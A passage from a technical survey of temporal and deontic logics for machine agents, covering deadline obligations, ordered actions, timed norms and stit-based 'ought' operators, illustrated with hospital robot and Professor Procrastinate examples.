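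As "until" is defined here, a delivery at exactly noon is on time. By contrast, a cake that arrives at the moment the wedding begins is late under Governatori and colleagues' rules. Either convention works, but a designer who combines rules from both sources has to choose one.

It is less obvious what to do about a deadline that never arrives. A tenant might be obliged to repaint the kitchen before the landlord's next visit, and the landlord might never visit again. Dignum and colleagues, who are the same four authors, describe three readings:

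- There can be no such obligation.
- There is an obligation, but it has no force, because the tenant can't violate it.
- The tenant must still repaint the kitchen at some time.

The 2004 formula gives the second reading. If δ never becomes true, no future can contain the forbidden combination, so the obligation holds trivially. The third reading would bring back the problem of the smoker who can always put off stopping.

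A similar case arises when the agent controls whether the deadline comes. Dutch drivers must signal before they turn off a road. A driver who never turns off never has to signal, so the rule is a condition on turning. Broersen therefore calls O(ρ ≤ δ) a deadline obligation only when the agent cannot put off δ indefinitely, as when δ is noon.

The operator also allows opposite duties, which axiom D rules out in SDL. A technician testing a lamp can have a duty to switch it on before midnight and a duty to switch it off before midnight, and can fulfil both by doing one at ten and the other at eleven. The definition does not let us combine two achievement obligations into one, so these duties do not imply an impossible duty to have the lamp both on and off at the same moment. If it is already midnight, only one moment remains, and the two duties together imply a violation.

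So far, it makes no difference who achieves ρ. Dignum and colleagues consider someone who is obliged to write the introduction to a paper but puts it off until a co-author gets tired of waiting and writes it. If the obligation is personal, the person who put it off has not fulfilled it. They therefore replace ρ with "agent a sees to it that ρ". They assume that seeing to something takes one step, so the agent must begin at least one moment before the deadline. In a hospital, the laboratory may not care who brings the sample, but someone assessing the robot will want to know whether the robot brought it.

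### Duties that are already fulfilled

This definition has the odd consequence that anything certain to happen before δ is also obligatory before δ. In particular, if ρ is true now, there is no future in which ρ stays false until δ, so O(ρ ≤ δ) is true for every δ. For example, a robot that is already whistling is obliged to whistle before noon and before every other deadline.

Broersen, Dignum and colleagues concede that this is odd. They trace it to defining the obligation only by what happens on failure, and suggest adding conditions for success. In *Meeting the Deadline*, the four authors work out a definition of this kind. It requires that, in every future:

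- δ arrives at some point, and there is no violation before then.
- If the agent sees to ρ before δ, there is never a violation afterwards.
- If the agent does not, there is a violation at δ, and it lasts forever.

With this change, a violation occurs if and only if the agent fails, which avoids the old result in many cases but not all. Suppose a robot is certain to whistle before noon, noon is certain to come, and no violation ever occurs. All three conditions hold in every future, so the robot is still obliged to whistle.

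The new definition also makes some real duties disappear. Suppose the robot must deliver the sample before noon, but in one future it delivers the sample on time and breaks an unrelated rule in the evening. There is then a violation after a success, so the second condition fails and the obligation to deliver no longer holds. This happens because Viol records only that the agent has violated something, not what. Dignum and colleagues recognise the need to link each violation to a particular obligation, since January's rent and February's rent are different debts. But they note that giving every obligation its own label would hide some conflicts between norms, such as the conflict between a duty to pay a conference fee and a later rule that forbids paying for conferences.

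Broersen's 2006 paper handles the whistling robot more effectively. It replaces the general Viol with a separate penalty condition for each obligation, such as being liable to a fine. It uses alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which extends CTL with operators for what agents can bring about by following a strategy. Broersen defines a "deliberate" obligation as one that exists only if the agent has some strategy for not complying. A robot that is already whistling has no such strategy, so it has no deliberate obligation to whistle. This seems the right test for a machine choosing what to do, because a duty it can't help fulfilling doesn't affect its choice.

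### Do deadlines chain?

Broersen, Dignum and colleagues state that O(ρ ≤ δ) and O(δ ≤ γ) together imply O(ρ ≤ γ), but their definition of the operator does not support this. If you must take your medicine before you brush your teeth, and must brush your teeth before you go to bed, it seems to follow that you must take your medicine before you go to bed. A counterexample under the definition is an evening with only one possible future, in which you never take the medicine.

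| Moment | What happens | Is Viol true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | no |
| 1 | you brush your teeth | yes |
| 2 | you go to bed | no |

The obligation to take the medicine before brushing holds because you brush without having taken it, and there is a violation at that moment. The obligation to brush before bed holds because you do brush before bed. But there is no violation at the moment you go to bed without having taken the medicine, so by the definition you have no obligation to take it before bed.

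Chaining does hold if violations persist, meaning that once Viol is true it stays true. Suppose you go to bed without taking the medicine. If you brushed your teeth earlier, Viol became true then and is still true at bedtime. If you did not, Viol is true at bedtime because you were obliged to brush before bed.

Dignum and colleagues admit that making violations permanent does not fit the ordinary practice of making up for a violation by paying a fine. Permanent violations also cause a logical problem when all obligations share one violation constant, Viol. O(ρ ≤ δ) is false only if some future reaches δ without ρ and without a violation. Once Viol is permanently true, no such future exists for any ρ or δ. After its first missed delivery, a robot would therefore be obliged to do everything, and its opposite, before every deadline. Separate penalty conditions, as in Broersen's later paper,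 would confine the problem to the obligation the robot had broken.

That paper lists chaining among the principles that are not valid, but then states that it holds for deliberate obligations. It fails for them too. In one counterexample, you have two options for the evening. You can brush without taking the medicine, which incurs a penalty, and then go to bed without incurring another. Or you can go straight to bed and incur the penalty for not brushing. Both obligations are deliberate because you can violate each of them and each violation has its penalty. But the first option still gets you to bed without medicine and without any penalty at bedtime.

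Broersen uses chaining in an account of Chisholm's paradox. Jones must tell his neighbours before he helps them, and must help them before it is too late, so he must tell them before it is too late. But it is already settled that he will not help, so he will incur the penalty for not helping whether or not he tells them. Telling them would gain him nothing, and the only obligation that still matters to his decision is to keep silent. Broersen sets aside the duty derived by chaining, so the conclusion that Jones should keep silent does not depend on it.

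Unrestricted chaining may not be desirable either. Because January always ends before February does, the odd result about certain events makes it obligatory that January end before February. With chaining, an obligation to pay by the end of January would then produce obligations to pay by the end of February and of every later month. Soldà and colleagues object to derived duties of this sort in logics that apply O to whole temporal formulas. Like those in Ross's paradox, such duties would distort any count of what an agent had fulfilled or violated.

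### Carrying an unmet duty forward

A customer who must pay on Monday or Tuesday, and who doesn't pay on Monday, must pay on Tuesday. Logicians use the term "propagation" for carrying forward an unmet duty in this way. The 2004 operator has this property by construction. If the robot must deliver the sample before noon and has not done so by ten o'clock, then at eleven every future in which noon passes still contains a delivery or a violation. Dignum and colleagues observe that the obligation formally continues even after the deadline. But this gives the robot little reason to deliver late, because noon on a particular day does not come again and the robot therefore can't violate the remaining duty.

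Propagation is harder to obtain in a logic that defines obligation by ideal worlds. The simplest way to combine LTL with SDL is to take their product. Each point in a model is then a history (a complete timeline) paired with a day. Temporal operators range over the days within a history, while O ranges over the ideal histories on the same day. The customer's case requires only three histories.

| History | Monday | Tuesday | Ideal? |
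|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays | does not pay | yes |
| B | does not pay | pays | yes |
| C (actual) | does not pay | does not pay | no |

On Monday the customer is obliged to pay that day or the next, because the customer does so in both ideal histories. The actual customer doesn't pay on Monday, so on Tuesday there should be an obligation to pay. But O(pay) is false on Tuesday, because history A is still ideal in the product and contains no payment that day.

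The product also makes next O(pay) equivalent to O(next pay), although the two have different validity times. The principle that the first implies the second is called "no learning", and its converse is called "no forgetting". Propagation conflicts with no learning. If the customer doesn't pay on Monday, they are obliged on Tuesday to pay that day, but on Monday they were not obliged to pay on Tuesday, because they could still have paid on Monday. The dentist who cancels tomorrow's appointment tonight is a counterexample to no forgetting, and some logics drop that principle to allow duties to be cancelled.

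Broersen and Brunel change the product so that an ideal history counts only if it has the same past as the actual one. On Tuesday this excludes A, where the customer paid on Monday, and leaves B, so the customer is now obliged to pay. But on Wednesday no ideal history shares the actual past, because the customer didn't pay on either day. The logic then switches to a lower level of ideality. These levels are much like the rankings that logicians use for contrary-to-duty obligations.

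The switch limits what the logic can guarantee. Broersen and Brunel show that obligations carry forward from states where the agent is violating no obligation about the present moment. Suppose the customer also parks illegally on Monday. The logic must then move to histories that include the illegal parking, and nothing guarantees that the customer pays on Tuesday in the best of these. The delivery robot in the cycle lane had the same problem, since breaking one rule could release it from an unrelated one. This is a serious weakness for a machine, which should still meet its other obligations after violating one.

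In *Decision Procedures for a Deontic Logic Modeling Temporal Inheritance of Obligations* (2009), Philippe Balbiani joined Broersen and Brunel to look for algorithms that decide which formulas are valid in logics of this kind. Their motive was practical, since engineers face the question of what happens to unmet obligations when verifying security policies.

Soldà and colleagues keep both no learning and no forgetting, and instead obtain propagation by adding a symbol, which they call a repeater, that copies a chosen formula from each moment to the next until a stopping condition occurs. In one of their examples, a person who has tested positive for a disease and is in quarantine must report the quarantine before testing negative. The repeater carries this duty forward each day until the person either reports or tests negative. On that day, it produces a punctual obligation to report, which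 is fulfilled if the person reports that day and violated otherwise. Each duty therefore leads to exactly one fulfilment or violation, which a program can count.

For a maintenance obligation, the repeater produces a punctual obligation at every moment until the deadline, so someone who leaves quarantine on Tuesday is still obliged to be in quarantine on Wednesday. For an achievement obligation, O(report) does not appear on days when the person is free to wait. A planning program that checked only current obligations would therefore find no reason to report early, so it would have to take the repeater into account as well. The repeater also stops at the deadline, so a debt that remains payable afterwards needs a further rule.

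## How can a logic require actions to be done in a given order?

A deadline limits when something must happen, but many duties also fix an order. Suppose a hospital robot must check a patient's identity, then give a drug, and then record the dose within ten minutes. Ordinary language blurs three requirements that such a rule might contain:

- The robot must never give the drug before it has checked.
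- The robot must check and then give the drug.
- Once the robot has given the drug, it must record the dose.

A robot can keep one of these and break another. The table assumes that any time limits have run out.

| What the robot does | Never give before checking | Check and then give | Once given, record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, finds the wrong patient, stops | kept | broken | kept |
| Checks, gives, never records | kept | kept | broken |
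| Gives, records, never checks | broken | broken | kept |
| Gives, then checks, then records | broken | broken | kept |
| Checks, gives, records | kept | kept | kept |

The hospital presumably wants the robot to stop when it finds the wrong patient, so "check and then give" needs a condition.

The LTL formula "not give until check" nearly expresses the first requirement, but it requires the robot to check at some point even if it never gives a dose. Adding the alternative "or never give" fixes this, but a single check would still cover every later dose.

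### Judging an action by where it leads

LTL treats "the robot gives the drug" as a sentence that is true at some moments. In 1988 John-Jules Meyer, later one of the four authors of the deadline operator, instead put the names of actions after O, P and F, as von Wright had done in 1951. As Meyer explains in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), the system builds on dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs. There, [α]p means that p is true after every way of carrying out the action α, and ⟨α⟩p means that p is true after at least one. A semicolon puts actions in order, so "check; give" means checking and then giving. With V as the violation constant, the definitions are:

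- F(α) = [α]V: an action is forbidden if doing it leads to a violation.
- P(α) = ¬F(α): an action is permitted if it is not forbidden.
- O(α) = F(not-α): an action is obligatory if not doing it is forbidden.

For sequences, Meyer obtains these rules:

- F(α; β) ↔ [α]F(β)
- O(α; β) ↔ O(α) ∧ [α]O(β)
- P(α; β) ↔ ⟨α⟩P(β)

The second rule depends on what it means not to do a sequence. The robot fails to do "check; give" if it does something other than checking, or if it checks and then does something other than giving. O(check; give) forbids both failures. Forbidding the first is O(check). Forbidding the second means that the robot must give after it has checked, which is [check]O(give). The robot therefore has a duty to check now and acquires a duty to give once it has checked.

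That second duty arises after every check, even when the check finds the wrong patient. Meyer's language has conditional actions, so a designer can write "check; if the identity matches, give, otherwise call a nurse". The third requirement is [give]O(record).

"Never give before checking" is harder to express because dynamic logic is used to reason forward from an action to its results. Claßen and Delgrande report that Meyer and two co-authors wanted to reason backward directly but would have needed a substantial extension of the logic. They instead expressed "tell before you help" as a ban on the sequence of not telling and then helping. The robot's version would be F(not-check; give), which covers only the step just before the dose. A robot that checked, washed its gripper and then gave the drug would violate this rule even though it had checked. It seems better to add a fact, "checked",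 that becomes true when the robot checks, and to write ¬checked → F(give). The designer must then decide when "checked" becomes false again, for example after each dose.

Obligations in this logic also concern the next step. Claßen and Delgrande point out that, in Chisholm's example, Jones violates O(help) even if he tells his neighbours and then helps them, because he did not help them first.

### Can a later step excuse an earlier one?

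Ron van der Meyden objected to the rule for permitted sequences. In Meyer's logic, whether a sequence is permitted depends only on whether there is a violation when the whole sequence has ended. If opening a door is permitted after killing the president, then killing the president and then opening the door is permitted too. The same problem can arise with the hospital robot. Suppose it gives a drug without checking, which makes V true, and V is false again once it has recorded the dose. Then F(give) and P(give; record) are both true.

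Making V permanent would forbid every later action, including recording the dose, so each rule needs its own violation constant, as with deadlines. If V-id stands for a missing identity check and V-rec for a missing record, an unchecked dose makes V-id permanently true but leaves V-rec false, so the robot still has a reason to record. But the identity rule gives it no reason to check before the next dose, because V-id will be true whatever it does. The designer must also rank the combinations of violations by hand. Claßen and Delgrande note that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rules; ten rules have 1,024.

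Van der Meyden's own solution was to judge each step. Some steps are "green", meaning permitted, and a run is green only if every step in it is green. Giving an unchecked drug is not a green step, so nothing the robot does later can make the run green. In *The dynamic logic of permission*, Van der Meyden (1990) argued that legal information systems need two notions of permission. The weaker kind holds if at least one way of doing the action is acceptable, while free choice permission holds only if every way is. A robot with free choice permission to give the drug by mouth or by injection may pick either, but with the weaker kind, one of them might still be forbidden.

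Marek Sergot and Robert Craven coloured states as well as steps. In their system, a green step from a green state leads to another green state, so any step from a green state to a red one must be red. This constraint does not apply to steps that start in a red state. After an unchecked dose, recording can therefore be a green step even if the state stays red, which is what the hospital needs.

Fengkui Ju and Karl Nygren (in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) argue that judging each step in isolation is not enough. Drinking and then driving is commonly forbidden, but driving and then drinking is not, although both sequences contain the same two actions. In another of their examples, a father may give each of his twin daughters any amount of pocket money up to £10. Giving one daughter £1 is acceptable, and so is giving the other £10, but doing both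 is unfair.

Ju and Nygren therefore attach legality to histories. Two relations list the legal and illegal continuations of each sequence of past states. F(drink | drive) means that after some way of drinking, some way of driving is illegal. The earlier action is written first, unlike the condition in O(p/q), which is written second. The robot's precedence rule becomes two statements, F(skip | give) and P(check | give), where "skip" means doing nothing. The second is a free choice permission, so it also makes giving ten times the dose legal unless "give" means giving the prescribed amount.

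A designer could get much the same result by colouring steps and storing "has drunk" in the state, as with "checked" above. Ju and Nygren's logic has the advantage of letting the designer choose how the parts of a sequence affect the whole. Under one optional principle, if an action is forbidden, so is that action followed by another, provided the second can always follow the first. This blocks van der Meyden's counterexample. Ju and Nygren call this principle "excluded Robin Hood" because, if stealing from the rich is forbidden, so is stealing from the rich and then giving to the poor.

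Their logic covers only permission and prohibition. They leave obligation for later because it is difficult to define omitting a sequence of actions. The logic can therefore express a rule against giving an unchecked dose, but not a rule that the robot must give or record a dose.

### Obligations over programs

A robot usually carries out a plan, and it can compare plans before it acts. *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2020) ranks such plans by how well they comply with a set of rules. The situation calculus is a logic of action in which a situation is the list of actions performed so far. Researchers have used GOLOG, a programming language built on this logic, to control mobile robots. Its programs can combine actions in sequence, test conditions and leave choices open.

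A rule δ ⇒ γ means that if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ. Claßen and Delgrande divide these rules into two kinds. Non-temporal rules concern how the agent performs a single action. "If the robot gives the drug, it ought to give it slowly" is one, and so is the rule in the gentle murder paradox. Temporal rules concern the neighbouring action and have a subscript for "afterwards" or "before":

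- give ⇒before check
- give ⇒after record

The logic applies these rules to each pair of consecutive actions. A pair scores 0 if it complies with both rules and, for these two rules, 1 otherwise. The scores add up over the run. Suppose the robot has just arrived at the bedside. If it checks, gives and records, its total is 0. Leaving at once also scores 0, because neither rule requires a dose. Giving and recording without checking scores 1, and giving without checking or recording scores 2, so the robot still has a reason to record after an unchecked dose. This improves on a permanent V-id, because a second unchecked dose adds another point.

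Skipping the check gets no worse a score than skipping the record, although it is far more dangerous. The scores depend on which rules apply only when others are broken, and the designer cannot mark one rule as more serious than another.

Claßen and Delgrande show how to compile the rules into an ordinary description of actions and their effects. This description includes a number that starts at 0 and rises with each bad action, and a standard planner can minimise it. This makes the approach practical, since the planner needs no deontic reasoning.

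The 2020 rules are limited to single actions because of a problem with negation. If "not eating a pizza" covered every change of situation that eating a pizza does not produce, it would include travelling back to the start of time. But if negation covered only changes that some actions could produce, checking and then giving would count as a way of not checking, because it is a different list of actions from checking alone.

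In their 2021 paper, Claßen and Delgrande adopt Meyer's account of negation for longer programs and show that their new logic includes Meyer's. Both logics have the odd consequence that a robot can carry out a program and its negation with the same actions. Suppose a program consists of either checking or checking and confirming with a nurse, followed by giving the drug. A robot that checks, confirms and gives the drug has carried out the program. It has also carried out the program's negation, because the next thing it did after checking was something other than giving the drug.

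The 2021 version also adds "within k steps", so a rule can oblige the robot to record within three actions of giving the drug. As Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge, the steps are actions rather than minutes, so three quick actions and three slow ones count the same. Looking further ahead also causes a problem with rules about checking beforehand, such as "if the robot is going to give the drug within three steps, it ought to check now". The logic applies this rule again at every step, so a robot that checks, washes its gripper and gives the drug is penalised while washing, because the dose is one step away and it is not checking.

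### Actions that create duties

Under Claßen and Delgrande's rules, the robot has no stored list of duties. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) instead makes obligations part of the situation, so actions can change them just as they can change a door's position. In the paper's example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to have it locked. Locking it ends that obligation and creates another, to notify the manager. For the robot, giving the drug would create an obligation that the dose be on record, which is the third requirement, "once given, record".

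The main theorem is that an obligation-producing action creates its obligation, which persists until an action makes the required fact true, whatever else the agent does. This is useful for a robot that answers an alarm between giving the drug and recording it, because it still has the duty to record the drug afterwards. But the theorem provides no way for a doctor who takes over the paperwork to release the robot from that duty. Although the actions have times, the obligations have no deadlines, so a robot can postpone the record forever without breaking its duty.

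The logic also appears to end obligations incorrectly. As in SDL, something is obligatory if it is true in all of a situation's deontic alternatives. When an action fulfils a duty, Kalala and colleagues keep only the alternatives in which the required fact is false. They argue that this ends the obligation because the fact is no longer true in all the alternatives. But its negation is now true in all of them, so once the robot has recorded the dose, it would be obligatory that the dose not be on record. To end the duty without creating the opposite one, the logic would have to keep some alternatives in which the fact is true and some in which it is false.

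### Adding minutes

None of these logics expresses "within ten minutes". *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider, 2021) attaches a time interval to each norm and evaluates a sequence of timestamped actions. If time is measured from when the robot reaches the bed, O[0,5](check) means that the robot must check at least once in the first five minutes. F[0,5](give) would mean that it must not give the drug at any point in that time. A conditional norm has a second interval, measured from the triggering action. The recording rule, O(record | [0,10] give), means that if the robot gives the drug, it must record the dose within the next ten minutes.

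The logic has a sequence operator, written with a semicolon, and a reparation operator, read as "or else". Kharraz and colleagues illustrate both with a delivery service. The customer must collect a parcel at home between days 3 and 5, or else collect it from the post station within seven days of a missed-delivery notice. After that, the customer may return the goods within 30 days. The interval after a semicolon starts when the customer fulfils the preceding norm, so a customer who collects the parcel on day 3 can return it until day 33. Returning it on day 37 does not use this right, but it breaks no duty, because the logic has separate tests for whether people have fulfilled their duties and whether they have used their rights.

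For the robot, the reparation operator could express "check within five minutes, or else call a nurse within two". A robot that calls the nurse in time satisfies the combined norm, just like one that checks, so a hospital that knew only that the norm was satisfied could not tell compliance from repair. Kharraz and colleagues suggest adding a label that shows which option the agent took.

The sequence operator can also create an unsafe obligation. If the designer appends "; O[0,15](give)" to this norm, the interval for giving the drug starts after either option, so a robot that failed to check and called a nurse would then be obliged to give it.

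A conditional obligation applies only to the first occurrence of its trigger. A robot that gives two doses an hour apart therefore satisfies O(record | [0,10] give) by recording only the first. To require a record of every dose, the designer would have to issue a new norm for each one.

### What follows if the robot skips the check?

The robot's rule can now be written in two of these languages. In dynamic deontic logic, with separate violation constants, it consists of a precedence rule and a trigger:

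- ¬checked → F-id(give)
- [give]O-rec(record)

In timed dyadic deontic logic, the most direct translation is a chain, with illustrative limits for the first two steps:

- O[0,5](check); O[0,15](give); O[0,10](record)

Suppose the robot gives the drug at minute 2 without having checked.

| Question | Dynamic rules | Timed chain |
|---|---|---|
| When does the violation occur? | As soon as the robot gives the drug | At minute 5, if the robot has still not checked |
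| Must the robot still record the dose? | Yes, as its next step | No, because the interval for recording never starts |
| What if it checks at minute 4? | The violation remains, if violations persist | The check is on time, and the robot must give the drug by minute 19 |

The last entry is alarming because the robot can comply only by giving a second dose. The dose at minute 2 came before the check, so it does not count toward the chain. The chain requires a correct sequence to occur, but it does not forbid giving the drug outside that sequence.

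Adding the separate norm O(record | [0,10] give) restores the duty to record, and the robot violates it if the dose is not on record by minute 12. Precedence has no such simple fix, because the hospital needs a ban on giving the drug that ends when the robot checks, and intervals in this logic end at fixed times, not at events. The dynamic rules express that ban directly, but they can't express the ten minutes unless the designer adds a clock.

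## What ought an agent to do now if its later choices are uncertain?

Rules about sequences and deadlines apply to what an agent does over a period, but the agent has to act at one moment, when its own later choices and those of others are still open. Stit logic, named after "sees to it that", describes what an agent guarantees by its present choice. The philosopher John Horty combined it with values for the possible futures to work out what the agent ought to choose.

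### What an agent sees to

Stit logic uses branching time, in which several histories, or complete timelines, run through each moment. An action is the set of these histories that remain possible if the agent acts in that way. Each history through the moment belongs to exactly one of the agent's actions. The agent selects a set by acting, and other agents and chance determine which history in the set comes about.

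Suppose a hospital robot has to take a blood sample upstairs. The ramp is slow but reliable. The lift is faster but may get stuck, which would spoil the sample.

| History | Robot's action | State of the lift | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | takes the lift | works | sample arrives early | 10 |
| h2 | takes the lift | sticks | sample spoils | 0 |
| h3 | takes the ramp | works | sample arrives | 5 |
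| h4 | takes the ramp | sticks | sample arrives | 5 |

At a given moment on a given history, an agent sees to it that A if A is true on every history that the agent's action allows. On h1 the sample arrives, but the robot does not see to it that the sample arrives, because the same action could have led to h2, where it does not arrive. On h3 and h4 the robot does see to it that the sample arrives.

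By this definition, an agent also sees to anything that is certain to happen anyway. A stricter "deliberative" version requires that A be false on at least one history through the moment. Broersen's deliberate obligations exclude the whistling robot's duty to whistle in much the same way.

Stit logics usually also assume that agents choose independently, so any combination of their available actions can occur, and that an agent cannot choose now between histories that only separate later. For example, someone who accepts a task has not yet chosen between doing it and neglecting it.

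### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

The simplest way to add obligation would be to say that the robot ought to take the lift if it ought to be that the robot takes the lift. If the ideal histories are those with the highest value, the only ideal one is h1, in which the robot takes the lift. The robot would then have a duty to take the lift and risk the sample, however likely the lift was to stick.

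Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, argued for an operator that compares the agent's actions instead. Horty's 2001 book, *Agency and Deontic Logic*, develops it. For a finite number of actions, the definition has four steps:

1. One set of histories is at least as good as another if every history in the first is worth at least as much as every history in the second.
2. A state is a combination of choices by all the other agents. Nature can count as one of them.
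3. One action weakly dominates another if, in every state, the histories it leaves open are at least as good as those the other leaves open. It strictly dominates the other if the reverse is not also true.
4. The agent ought to see to it that A if A is true on every history in every action that no other action strictly dominates.

Taking the lift is better if it works and worse if it sticks, so neither action dominates the other and the robot may do either. It has no duty to see to it that the sample arrives, because taking the lift is undominated and doesn't guarantee arrival. This "dominance ought" therefore gives little guidance when each option could turn out better.

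Dividing the outcomes into states makes more comparisons possible. Suppose the robot is going by lift and can pack the sample in ice. With ice, the result is worth 10 if the lift works and 4 if it sticks. Without ice, those values are 8 and 0. The ranges of {10, 4} and {8, 0} overlap, so the first step alone can't rank them. But ice is better in both states, so the robot ought to use it.

When each agent has its own values, acting on dominance can leave everyone worse off. Shea-Blymyer describes a game in which one player has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, how many to give away. Keeping both is best for each player whatever the other does, so each ought to keep both. They then score 2 points each, but they would have scored 3 each if both had given away one shoe.

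### The fence as a choice

Prakken and Sergot's holiday cottage example is a useful test of this operator because the rule about white fences applies only when the owner breaks the ban on fences. Shea-Blymyer gives the owner three actions, each with a single outcome.

| Action | Outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | a fence of another colour | 7 |
| K2 | a white fence | 8 |
| K3 | no fence | 9 |

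K3 strictly dominates the other two, so it is the only undominated action. It guarantees that there is no fence, so the owner ought to see to it that there is none.

For a conditional obligation, the agent considers only the actions that leave at least one history on which the condition is true, and compares them only on those histories. If the condition is that there is a fence, K3 is excluded because it leaves no history with a fence. K2 dominates K1 by 8 to 7 and guarantees a white fence. The owner therefore ought to see to it that the fence is white, given that there is a fence.

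The third sentence in the puzzle is "there is a fence", which can mean three things:

- There is a fence on some history. This is true, because the owner could choose K1 or K2.
- The owner sees to it that there is a fence. This is true on the histories in K1 and K2, where the owner breaks the ban.
- There is a fence on every history, so it is unavoidable.

The first two readings are consistent with both regulations, but the third is not. If every history contains a fence, every action guarantees one, so the owner ought to see to it that there is a fence. Given the ban, the undominated actions would then have to guarantee both a fence and no fence, which no action can do.

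The logic remains consistent. In a model where the fence is unavoidable, the ban is false, while the conditional duty to have a white fence is still true. This duty usefully guides an owner who has to choose a colour, but the owner no longer counts as violating anything. Shea-Blymyer objects that people can reason about norms that nobody can meet, and that an owner should ideally paint the fence white even if every cottage had to have one. Attaching dates to the duties helps only if the fence can come down later.

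### Professor Procrastinate

In the fence case, a single choice settles the outcome. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a harder example in 1986, which Chung (2019) restates in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*. A professor is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. He is able to do this, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and the book would go unreviewed, which is the worst outcome.

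There are two main answers:

- Possibilists think that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him.
- Actualists deny this, because accepting would in fact lead to the worst outcome.

Actualists still agree that he ought to accept and write, since doing both would produce the best outcome. Nair (2021) points out in *Deontic Logic and Ethics* that they must therefore give up the principle that whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. "He accepts and writes" entails "he accepts", but on their view only the first is a duty. This case challenges the principle more seriously than Ross's letter does, because a professor who acted on the derived duty alone would do harm. Blumberg and Hawthorne find in *Inheritance* that the case raises doubts about the principle, but that other evidence strongly supports it.

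Nair uses a simplified version of a system by Lou Goble to show that actualism can be made into a consistent logic. In this logic, an act is obligatory if doing it would have a better outcome than not doing it. If the professor accepted, he would not write the review, which is worse than declining, so he ought to decline. Accepting and writing the review would be better than what he will actually do, so he ought to do that too. He cannot fulfil both duties, but in this logic they do not combine into a single, impossible duty to do both.

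In this system, duties also depend on what the agent actually does. Nair adapts an example by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman about someone invited to an ex-girlfriend's wedding, who would misbehave there. If he stays at home and behaves well, he ought to have declined. If he stays at home and behaves worse than he would have at the wedding, he ought to have accepted. He had the same options in both cases, including behaving well at home, so it seems strange that his own bad behaviour could change whether he ought to have accepted. The objection resembles the one to Carmo and Jones's logic, in which people could escape a duty by deciding not to fulfil it.

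### What is owed now and what is owed over time

Nair also uses the wedding to compute Horty's answer. The professor's case has the same structure, so the same values will do.

| History | First choice | Second choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | accept | write the review | 10 |
| h2 | accept | put it off | −5 |
| h3 and h4 | decline | do something else | 2 |

At the first moment, accepting leaves h1 and h2 open. Neither accepting nor declining dominates, because the value of declining, 2, lies between the two possible values of accepting, −5 and 10. The professor therefore has no duty to accept or to decline. He doesn't even have a duty to avoid accepting and then failing to write, because accepting is undominated and doesn't guarantee that he avoids this. Nair finds this hard to believe. If the professor does accept, he then ought to write, because writing dominates putting it off.

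This calculation would be the same if someone else decided whether the review got written, because the dominance ought treats the professor's later choices as outside the professor's control. Horty therefore added a second operator, and *Strategic Oughts* (2001), a chapter of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, applies it to the debate between actualists and possibilists. A strategy assigns an action to each moment the agent might reach, and the agent ought to see to whatever the undominated strategies guarantee. "Accept, then write" leads to an outcome worth 10 and dominates every other strategy, so the professor ought to accept, as the possibilists say.

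Horty saw no obvious way to represent the actualist's reasoning, but the conditional dominance ought comes close. The condition "he does not both accept and write" excludes h1. Accepting then yields only −5 and declining yields 2, so under this condition the professor ought to decline. The duty remains conditional because it is not yet settled that he won't write, so he can't use his laziness as an excuse. A friend who was sure the professor would never write could still use the conditional duty when advising him.

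Which operator to use for a machine should depend on how much control the machine has over its later actions. The strategic version suits a robot that carries out a stored plan unless someone interrupts it. A robot that plans again at each step, or that another program may send elsewhere halfway through, is more like the professor. It should not accept an urgent delivery merely because some strategy would complete the delivery.

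### Can a program reason in these logics?

A program cannot check every possible tree of histories, so it needs axioms and rules to derive what is true in all of them. The axioms and rules are sound if they prove only valid formulas, those true in every model, and complete if they prove every valid formula. A logic is decidable if some procedure can determine in finite time whether any given formula is valid.

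Yuko Murakami gave a finite set of axioms for Horty's dominance ought in 2004 and showed that the logic is decidable. Researchers later built this logic into a theorem prover for hospital robots. However, the logic has no temporal operators or conditional obligations, so it lacks the part of the theory that handles the fence. Shea-Blymyer reports Murakami's argument that this simplified logic is essentially SDL and has the same paradoxes.

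*A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) combines Murakami's axioms with a temporal stit logic by Emiliano Lorini. The combined logic has operators such as "always in the future" and "always in the past". It is neutral because its models mark some of each agent's choices as ideal without using values. An agent ought to see to whatever all its ideal choices guarantee. Every agent has at least one ideal choice at every moment, so no duty is impossible to fulfil. Van Berkel and Lyon proved their axioms sound and complete. They also showed how to add values to these models without changing which formulas are valid, so a designer can use the logic before deciding how to value outcomes.

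The values still need care. Some earlier stit logics gave each history a value of 1 or 0 for its whole length. This is too coarse even for the fence case, which needs three values. Time makes the problem worse. Once all the remaining histories have the same value, no action dominates another, and the agent's only duties are to see to what is certain anyway. Nobody can violate a duty after that, so no contrary-to-duty obligation can arise. Van Berkel and Lyon examined cases in which two agents each have two choices and a duty, and found three possible patterns:

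- If at least one agent complies, neither can violate any later duty.
- If at least one agent fails, neither can violate any later duty.
- Later violations are possible only if exactly one agent fails.

None of these is acceptable for a machine that should make amends after a failure. Van Berkel and Lyon suggest using a larger range of values. They left open whether their logic is decidable.

In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) proved that a related logic is decidable. In an interpreted system, each history is a numbered series of stages, which gives "next" and "until" a direct meaning. At each stage, every agent has at least one allowed action, and an agent ought to see to whatever all its allowed actions guarantee. The logic can express a borrower's duty to pay interest each year until repaying the loan. It can also describe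 how a choice creates duties. For example, if someone accepts an offer for a phone, at the next stage the buyer ought to pay and the seller ought to hand over the phone.

Shea-Blymyer's survey states that it is undecidable whether a stit formula about two or more agents can be true. That is too broad, since Rong and Ding's logic is decidable and covers any finite number of agents. Their logic has operators for each agent and for all of them together, whereas the undecidability results concern logics with an operator for every possible group.

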